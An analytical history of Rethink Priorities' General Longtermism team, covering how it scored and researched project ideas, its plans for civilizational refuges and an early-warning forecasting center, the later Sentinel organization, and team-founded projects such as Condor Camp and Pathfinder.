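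Adding up weighted scores handles cost badly, whatever the weights. A project that costs a hundred times as much as another must achieve a hundred times as much to be equally cost-effective, but in a weighted sum it loses only a few points. That is tolerable for a quick sort of 100 ideas, as long as someone looks at the costs properly afterward.

One purpose of the team's "research speedruns" was to help choose projects. In these shallow studies, a researcher defined a project more clearly and looked at its likely cost-effectiveness, its risks and what other people were already doing. Zhang estimated that each took about ten hours, while Buhl gave 10–15 hours in Rethink Priorities' *Scalable longtermist projects*. At the team's average cost of $159,000 per researcher-year, each study would cost around $1,000. The team planned at least 20 and had finished 13 when FTX collapsed and the team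 stopped to reconsider.

Fellows and assistants wrote the speedruns in their first months on the team, with no expertise in the subjects they studied. The speedruns were partly meant as practice, and Buhl warned readers to expect mistakes. Even so, the speedruns changed a lot of decisions. The team later estimated that 5–10 more hours of study would lead it to drop an idea about 40% of the time, roughly the rate it had seen in late 2022. If that many well-scored ideas fail after a day or so of reading, the scores were a weak guide and $1,000 was a reasonable price for the extra check.

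Buhl planned to publish only three of the 13, including one on prizes for AI alignment research and one on scaling up food production in a nuclear winter. The others were only of internal interest, had grown into larger projects, would take too long to prepare or had to stay private. A reader of Zhang's December 2022 review had warned that the public would get a skewed sample if the team never revealed which ideas had looked bad. Zhang agreed to share the topics by default, and Buhl listed them with the reason for publishing or withholding each. But readers can't tell from a topic such as "civilisation restart manuals" what the researcher concluded.

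Some ideas received longer studies. Jam Kraprayoon, a research fellow, examined whether buildings should install ultraviolet lamps on a large scale to kill airborne germs. He found the case reasonably convincing and then studied how to speed up the technology. With 1Day Sooner, a health advocacy group, he produced a report on indoor air and sent comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency. He also ran surveys on Americans' views of the lamps.

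Buhl looked at support for independent researchers, who live on grants and often lack colleagues, mentors and an employer. She compared an open-ended fellowship with an organization that would give researchers a lasting affiliation, and thought the area was promising. Räuker had studied recruitment for AI safety in April 2022, before the speedruns began, and found two ideas that seemed ready to try. He then left for AI governance work, and by December nobody was working on either idea.

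### Smaller projects and the list of twenty

By then the team had largely stopped looking for megaprojects, because it found cost-effective small projects more easily. The loss of funding was a further reason. If the movement's money fell to a quarter of its earlier level in 2022, as Zhang guessed, and the risk stayed the same, the average price per basis point under his friend's method also falls to a quarter, from $30 million to $7.5 million in the example above. Zhang concluded in his review for Rethink Priorities that only the most robust or valuable megaprojects still deserved funding, and that researching new ones and running expensive trials of them had also become less attractive.

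The 2023 plan allotted 65% of the team's time to entrepreneurial work, which began with another search for ideas and an improved scoring model. In March, Buhl (2023) asked for suggestions in *What longtermist projects would you like to see implemented?* and said that the team hoped to start two or three projects that year. By May the target was one project by the end of October. The team dropped the strategy research in June. That research was to begin with the question of what kind of effective altruism movement people should want, and Snodin had acknowledged that a fairly junior team could easily make little progress on such questions.

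The search produced about 300 ideas, four-fifths of them from outside the team. Three researchers scored them, spending about two minutes on each, and specialists commented on the best. One researcher then spent half an hour on each of the top 30, and a colleague checked the reasoning. The whole process took about 100 hours. Rethink Priorities published twenty of the results, leaving out some of the most promising because they were confidential, sensitive or especially risky.

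The team tentatively put five first:

- better information security at leading AI companies
- agreements between those companies on safety standards
- training and recruiting people for AI policy
- helping researchers move from making AI more capable to making it safer
- finding buyers for technologies that protect against pandemics, such as germicidal lamps

Eleven of the twenty concerned only AI, partly because the team believed that AI accounted for a large majority of existential risk. The 40% estimate also applies here, so another day's work would probably have ruled out about eight of the twenty. The list repeated several ideas from 2022, including alignment prizes and support for independent researchers. It also included a project to find errors in effective altruist research, much like the exercise Zhang had suggested in 2021.

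The list was the team's work rather than Zhang's. Buhl wrote most of it, and Kraprayoon wrote about half of the project descriptions. They did not estimate a cost per basis point for any of the twenty projects, and they stressed that each one's value would depend heavily on who founded it.

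## How projects were started

Every project on the team's lists needed someone to run it. In his December 2022 review for Rethink Priorities, Zhang described three ways to bring founders and projects together.

The team put most of its effort into choosing projects first and then finding founders for them. It would pick ideas that looked good assuming an ideal founder was available, and narrow them to five to ten by studying their feasibility. Then it would try to recruit founders and keep the best matches. It could also start with founders, by listing capable people it knew and asking which promising project suited each of them. Or it could find someone else's existing organization and help with its administration.

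Assuming an ideal founder makes ideas easier to compare, but it leaves out how hard that founder may be to find. Suppose an underground shelter would do 100 units of good with an ideal founder, and the team has a 5% chance of finding one. A mentoring scheme would do 20 units with an ideal founder, and the team has a 50% chance of finding one. The shelter ranks first when an ideal founder is assumed, but if a failed search achieves nothing, looking for its founder would do 5 units of good on average, compared with 10 for the scheme.

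Zhang thought that great founders, and a good fit between founder and project, were among the most important causes of success. Fit mattered even more when the team itself lacked the skills a project needed, because then it could neither run a good trial nor give much advice. In Rethink Priorities' *concrete projects for reducing existential risk*, the team wanted to encourage only a few well-placed people to work on safety agreements between AI companies. It thought each additional person trying to arrange an agreement could make one harder to reach, which means that a poor founder in such an area can reduce a better one's chances.

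### Refuges

Zhang had been excited for several years about refuges, shelters where a group of people could survive a catastrophe that overwhelmed everyone outside. His early specification was an underground shelter for more than 100 people, with the entry controls of a laboratory that handles the most dangerous germs. It would hold over 5,000 frozen embryos and enough food, fuel and technical equipment to last more than 30 years.

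By April 2022, Zhang and two other people had worked part-time on a plan. In *Help us make civilizational refuges happen* (2022), he gave three purposes for a refuge:

- Scientists could develop vaccines and treatments there during a biological catastrophe, in relative safety.
- A group of people, with information and materials, could rebuild after civilization collapsed.
- Certain values and ideas could survive a collapse, such as impartial concern for others, "assuming it is good to do so".

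The group thought all three were plausible and concentrated on refuges for scientists and refuges for values, which would need to be rather different. The scientists would be trying to save people outside, so they would need a laboratory and a way to get a vaccine out. A refuge for values is useful mainly if most people outside die, and someone has to decide in advance whose values to preserve. The group expected refuges to help against many kinds of disaster, but not against an enemy that would pursue the survivors, as a hostile AI might.

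The project lacked a detailed technical plan and a chief executive who was both able and willing to lead it. The existing write-up ran to about 10 pages, and Zhang wanted it expanded to about 40 within four to six weeks. Without the longer version, the group could not usefully discuss a feasibility study with an architecture firm or attract the best specialists from outside effective altruism. Funders were potentially interested, but only if the project had a good initial team and plan.

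Zhang asked for a technically competent volunteer or contractor, and encouraged readers to pitch rival plans to funders. One reader suggested that Elon Musk's proposed colony on Mars would be the greatest refuge. Zhang answered that it would cost many times more, would not be much safer, and would be far harder to rebuild from after most catastrophes. But he thought people who knew how to keep astronauts alive could help design a refuge on Earth.

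He also recommended two grants. One let Tereza Flidrova, who was training as an architect, explore how to advance work on shelters. The other let an engineer, whom Zhang did not name, find out whether he was suited to leading such work. That August, Flidrova helped organize a residential retreat in Oxford, which the organizers hoped might lead to an organization to build shelters.

The invitation, *Apply to join SHELTER Weekend this August* (2022), listed questions for the participants, including who would manage a shelter in the years before a catastrophe, what social problems its occupants would face, and how large new shelters would have to be to add anything to the natural, public and private ones that already exist. It would have been better to settle the last question before looking for a chief executive, because a new refuge adds little if remote islands and government bunkers would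 already keep enough people alive.

In his December review, Zhang wrote that the refuges project had made noticeably less progress in 2022 than he had hoped. He had not found a team that was an excellent fit to lead all of it. He didn't know whether effective altruism lacked people with the right experience, whether he had given the search too little time, or whether he had misjudged how hard the project was.

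By then he thought building a full refuge fell below the bar for longtermist funding, for two reasons. First, he now expected advanced AI fairly soon. A refuge takes years to build, and the sooner AI transforms the world, for better or worse, the less time the refuge has to be useful against other dangers. Second, longtermists had much less money than he had believed a year earlier, which especially affects a project that needs a large sum before it protects anybody.

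Zhang called this his own light impression, and had not consulted large funders or modeled it in detail. He still favored doing enough preliminary research to have a refuge ready to build, and thought some cheaper ways to help civilization survive a disaster might be worth their cost. But he thought he had done a "mediocre-to-poor job" of making those happen, and said he was unlikely to do much more in the area.

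Other people continued to work on shelters. In June 2023, Flidrova published a report on existing shelters and other precedents, and a dissertation on how people get along in confined spaces. In December 2024, the EA Forum's *Existential risk* page listed a post arguing that a shelter against "mirror" organisms might cost as little as $10,000 per person in materials. Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes that are built from mirror-image molecules and that immune systems might fail to recognize. At that price, the materials for 100 people would cost $1 million, although labor and decades of operation would add a great deal. If such estimates are accurate, they weaken Zhang's argument from cost but not his argument from AI.

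### A center for early warnings

Zhang's other main search for a founder was in forecasting. Most work on forecasting deals with the next three years or less, and it is unclear whether anyone can predict much further, though longtermists often justify this work by the need to see decades ahead. In *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (March 2022), Zhang argued that forecasters who can see only a few weeks ahead could still protect the distant future by raising the alarm before a catastrophe with permanent effects begins.

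He imagined a private organization of 50 to 1,000 people, organized somewhat like a hedge fund. Most of them would gather data, follow the news or write precise questions, and the rest would forecast. In a pandemic the center would work like this:

1. "Cold teams" go through all the questions every 3 to 12 months. They estimate, for example, the chance that a pandemic with a 100% fatality rate breaks out in the next year, and the chance that one starts in a particular city.
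2. "Signal teams" look for news that should change those estimates, such as an unusual number of pneumonia cases or sick laboratory workers.
3. "Hot teams" revise the overall probability within 24 hours of a new signal. If the danger looks real, other staff join them.
4. When the probability passes a threshold set in advance, the center alerts people who can act, such as Open Philanthropy or a specialized crisis team.

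An example with invented numbers shows how the threshold would work. A cold team puts the chance that a deadly pandemic is starting in a given month at 1 in 10,000. A signal team then finds a cluster of pneumonia cases that is 100 times as likely if such a pandemic is starting as if it isn't, which raises the probability to about 1%. Next comes evidence that the disease spreads easily between people. This evidence is ten times as likely if the pandemic is starting, so it raises the probability to about 9%. If the threshold is 5%, the center sounds the alarm.

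About ten in eleven alarms at that level would be false. That may be acceptable when the alternative is human extinction, but people who have dropped everything for several false alarms may ignore the next one. A higher threshold would reduce this problem but leave less warning time.

AI was a less clear case because nobody knew which warning signs to watch for. A pandemic can be detected through sick people, and Zhang could at least roughly define the event to forecast: an incurable disease that kills everyone it infects, spreads from each person to more than four others, and has already infected more than 1,000. He had no equivalent for AI. He hoped that researchers would identify the warning signs over the next ten years while the center grew, so that trained forecasters would be ready once the right questions were known. Until then, the center might spend years without a useful question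 about AI, the danger that most worried the team.

Zhang wanted the forecasts to be private by default. A public prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts, could work well with very large numbers of traders. But he expected a market to waste much of the forecasters' time if there were fewer than about 1,000 of them, because they would duplicate each other's research instead of dividing it up. He pointed out that few companies organize their own staff as a market. Private forecasters could also study dangerous subjects, such as how a pathogen might spread, without publicizing them, and could release the harmless results later.

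These are good reasons to keep some forecasts private. But outsiders can't check a private center's record, so they have less reason to believe it when it asks them to act. Zhang gives this drawback little weight.

In the comments, one reader objected that the post assumed lead time was valuable without arguing for it. The reader wanted examples of useful actions that a few weeks' warning would make possible, and an estimate of their value. Zhang had written that many effective altruists would drop their other work, some would go into seclusion, and others would warn contacts in government, but he had not said how much any of this would help.

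Zhang accepted that his title implied a general argument when the post developed only one hypothetical example, and he later changed the title. He also paid Sage, a forecasting consultancy, to turn the main points of disagreement into questions that forecasters could answer. When asked about this later, he said that Sage had written some questions but he had never got around to reviewing them. The objection about what to do with three weeks' notice remained unanswered.

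Zhang's own post contained evidence for the objection. He noted that effective altruists had recognized the danger of COVID-19 early and then mostly bought food and masks for themselves. Some had also foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but nobody planned how to evacuate effective altruists there until the war had begun. To address this, he suggested considering a crisis team to work with the center, whose members would work very few hours until an emergency. A warning would also have been useful for the refuge, which could protect people from a pandemic only if they got inside before they were infected.

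### Farpoint and Sentinel

One reader of the forecasting post, known publicly as Alex D, responded enthusiastically. He had experience in forecasting, epidemiology, management, and intelligence on epidemics and cyber threats, and Zhang considered him in many ways the ideal founder. The two met weekly for several months. By December 2022 they had tentatively named the project Farpoint and were looking for funding, with Alex D as its head and Zhang as an occasional adviser.

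Zhang considered this a tentative success for founder search, but warned that it was at a very early stage and might be hard to repeat. The method at least took little effort, since the founder came forward after Zhang published a job description. Zhang had also tried to build a general system for matching founders to projects, but reported that it had produced nothing very interesting. Farpoint does not appear to have launched publicly under that name.

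A similar organization, Sentinel, did start in 2024. It combines a team of forecasters with volunteers who are supposed to act in an emergency, much like the version of Zhang's center with a crisis team. In *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, its founder, Nuño Sempere, traces it to a different proposal, an emergency response team called ALERT that Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech had conceived and that never came together. He does not mention Zhang or Farpoint in that account.

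When Sentinel asked for money in November 2024, Saul Munn posted the request on its behalf and commented that Zhang's post summed up his own thoughts on strategy "pretty well". That comment isn't enough to count Sentinel as a product of the General Longtermism team.

Sentinel tests the idea more fairly than it tests the team. Before founding it, Sempere and another forecaster predicted the invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead. They made roughly $19,000 on prediction markets, but could not help enough people leave or otherwise prepare for the war. The forecasters later warned of an Iranian attack on Israel a week before it happened and again the day before. Sentinel's emergency team partly assembled around the attack and learned how to assemble faster, but took no action. The early warnings protected few people or none in both cases.

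By November 2025, Sentinel was spending about $300,000 a year and employed five part-time forecasters, far fewer than Zhang's 50 to 1,000 staff. Unlike Zhang, it had also chosen to work publicly. In *Sentinel*, Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere (2025) reported that its weekly newsletter had grown from 552 to 3,936 subscribers in a year, and they hoped that a public reputation would make people listen in a crisis. They had given less attention to emergency response, the part of the plan that would use a warning to protect people, because they lacked money.

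Sur and Sempere estimated that with its full budget of about $1.6 million, Sentinel would avert 3.5 basis points of existential risk, with a range from 0.4 to 11. Their central estimate comes to under $500,000 per basis point, less than 1/200 of the $100 million that Zhang had been comfortable paying. Even their low estimate, 0.27 basis points per million dollars, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the best plausible project in Rethink Priorities' later comparison of imaginary projects. They conceded that their estimate might be too optimistic because it was their own. That seems likely, since there is no example yet of a Sentinel warning that prevented serious harm.

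Sentinel was still operating on April 20, 2026, when Sempere (2026) published its forecasters' estimate of a 14% chance of a cyberattack causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year. Its subscribers and forecasts are evidence of a working organization with an audience. The accuracy of the forecasts is harder to judge because Sentinel picks its own questions, which may be easier or harder than other forecasters'.

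### Founders on the team

Neither of Zhang's searches for an outside founder had produced a running organization by the end of 2022. Two projects did start that year, each with a team member as a cofounder.

Renan Araujo cofounded and ran Condor Camp, which looks for talented Brazilian students and introduces them to longtermist work. Its first workshop brought 13 students to Cusco, Peru, in the summer of 2022. Afterward, some participants founded the first effective altruism group at a Brazilian university and the country's first university group on AI safety. Zhang's review credited the camp with the creation of these groups. This is fairly believable because the groups did not exist before, although the organizers had picked unusually able students who might have found other useful things to do.

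The camp also outlasted its founder's involvement. According to Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, Carmen Medina took over from Araujo as director after the pilot and a year of experiments, and Rethink Priorities remained the project's fiscal sponsor. In a testimonial there for Rethink Priorities, Medina wrote that the program could have a sizeable impact, judging by the early effects of the pilot. Any effect on existential risk depends on what the students do in their careers and would take years to appear.

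Ben Snodin cofounded Pathfinder with Claire Boine. It helped professionals with at least five years' experience find work that would do more good. It offered up to five advice sessions each, as well as coaching, mentoring, peer groups and introductions to employers. Snodin stepped back after September 2022, and Boine remained the contact for funders. By December, Pathfinder had served or was serving 110 participants, and it planned to take on 166 more in 2023.

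The count of 110 participants measures activity. Estimating the benefit would require knowing how many participants changed jobs, how many would have done so anyway, and how much better the new work was. Zhang's review gives none of these figures, which is understandable for a project a few months old.

These two projects avoided the hardest part of founder search, since Rethink Priorities already employed the founders and paid them while they tried out the idea. However, a small research team can found only projects that suit its members. This team had people who could run a student camp or a career service, but nobody who could lead the building of a refuge.

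### Support and trial grants

The Special Projects team at Rethink Priorities followed the third route, supporting organizations that already had founders. Zhang had argued that many promising longtermist projects were stuck for lack of administrative help, and he encouraged Rethink Priorities to provide it. He said his main contribution was "just saying that such a team should be created". Colleagues designed and set up the team, and Carolyn Footitt led it as acting director in 2022.

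The team helped Rethink Priorities staff launch their own projects, which would later close or become independent. It also offered fiscal sponsorship, for a fee, to outside projects, whose founders kept control of them. Zhang's team helped decide which applicants to accept.

Rethink Priorities later named Condor Camp, Epoch, ERA and Successif as successes that it had launched or supported, without saying which it had launched and which it had only supported. Launching an organization is a very different contribution from supporting one. Epoch, which studies trends in AI, is better known than anything the General Longtermism team founded. If Epoch could have found another sponsor, Rethink Priorities deserves credit only for saving it some time and trouble.

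Zhang's outside grantmaking gave him another way to help founders. With a grant, someone like Flidrova could spend a few months finding out whether a project suited her before anyone committed to building it. This costs little compared with hiring the wrong chief executive, and the funder learns something about the project even if the trial fails.

Zhang found the questions that grant applications raised "moderately helpful" in choosing what to research. Combining research with grantmaking also carried a risk, because he had sometimes spent years hoping that someone would take up an idea he then recommended for a grant. Even so, a few months after making recommendations on refuges, he concluded that full construction wasn't worth funding.

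Zhang said he had taken the regranting seriously and was pretty proud of the grants, which he thought had made valuable work possible. After FTX collapsed, he thought he would most likely do less grantmaking in 2023.
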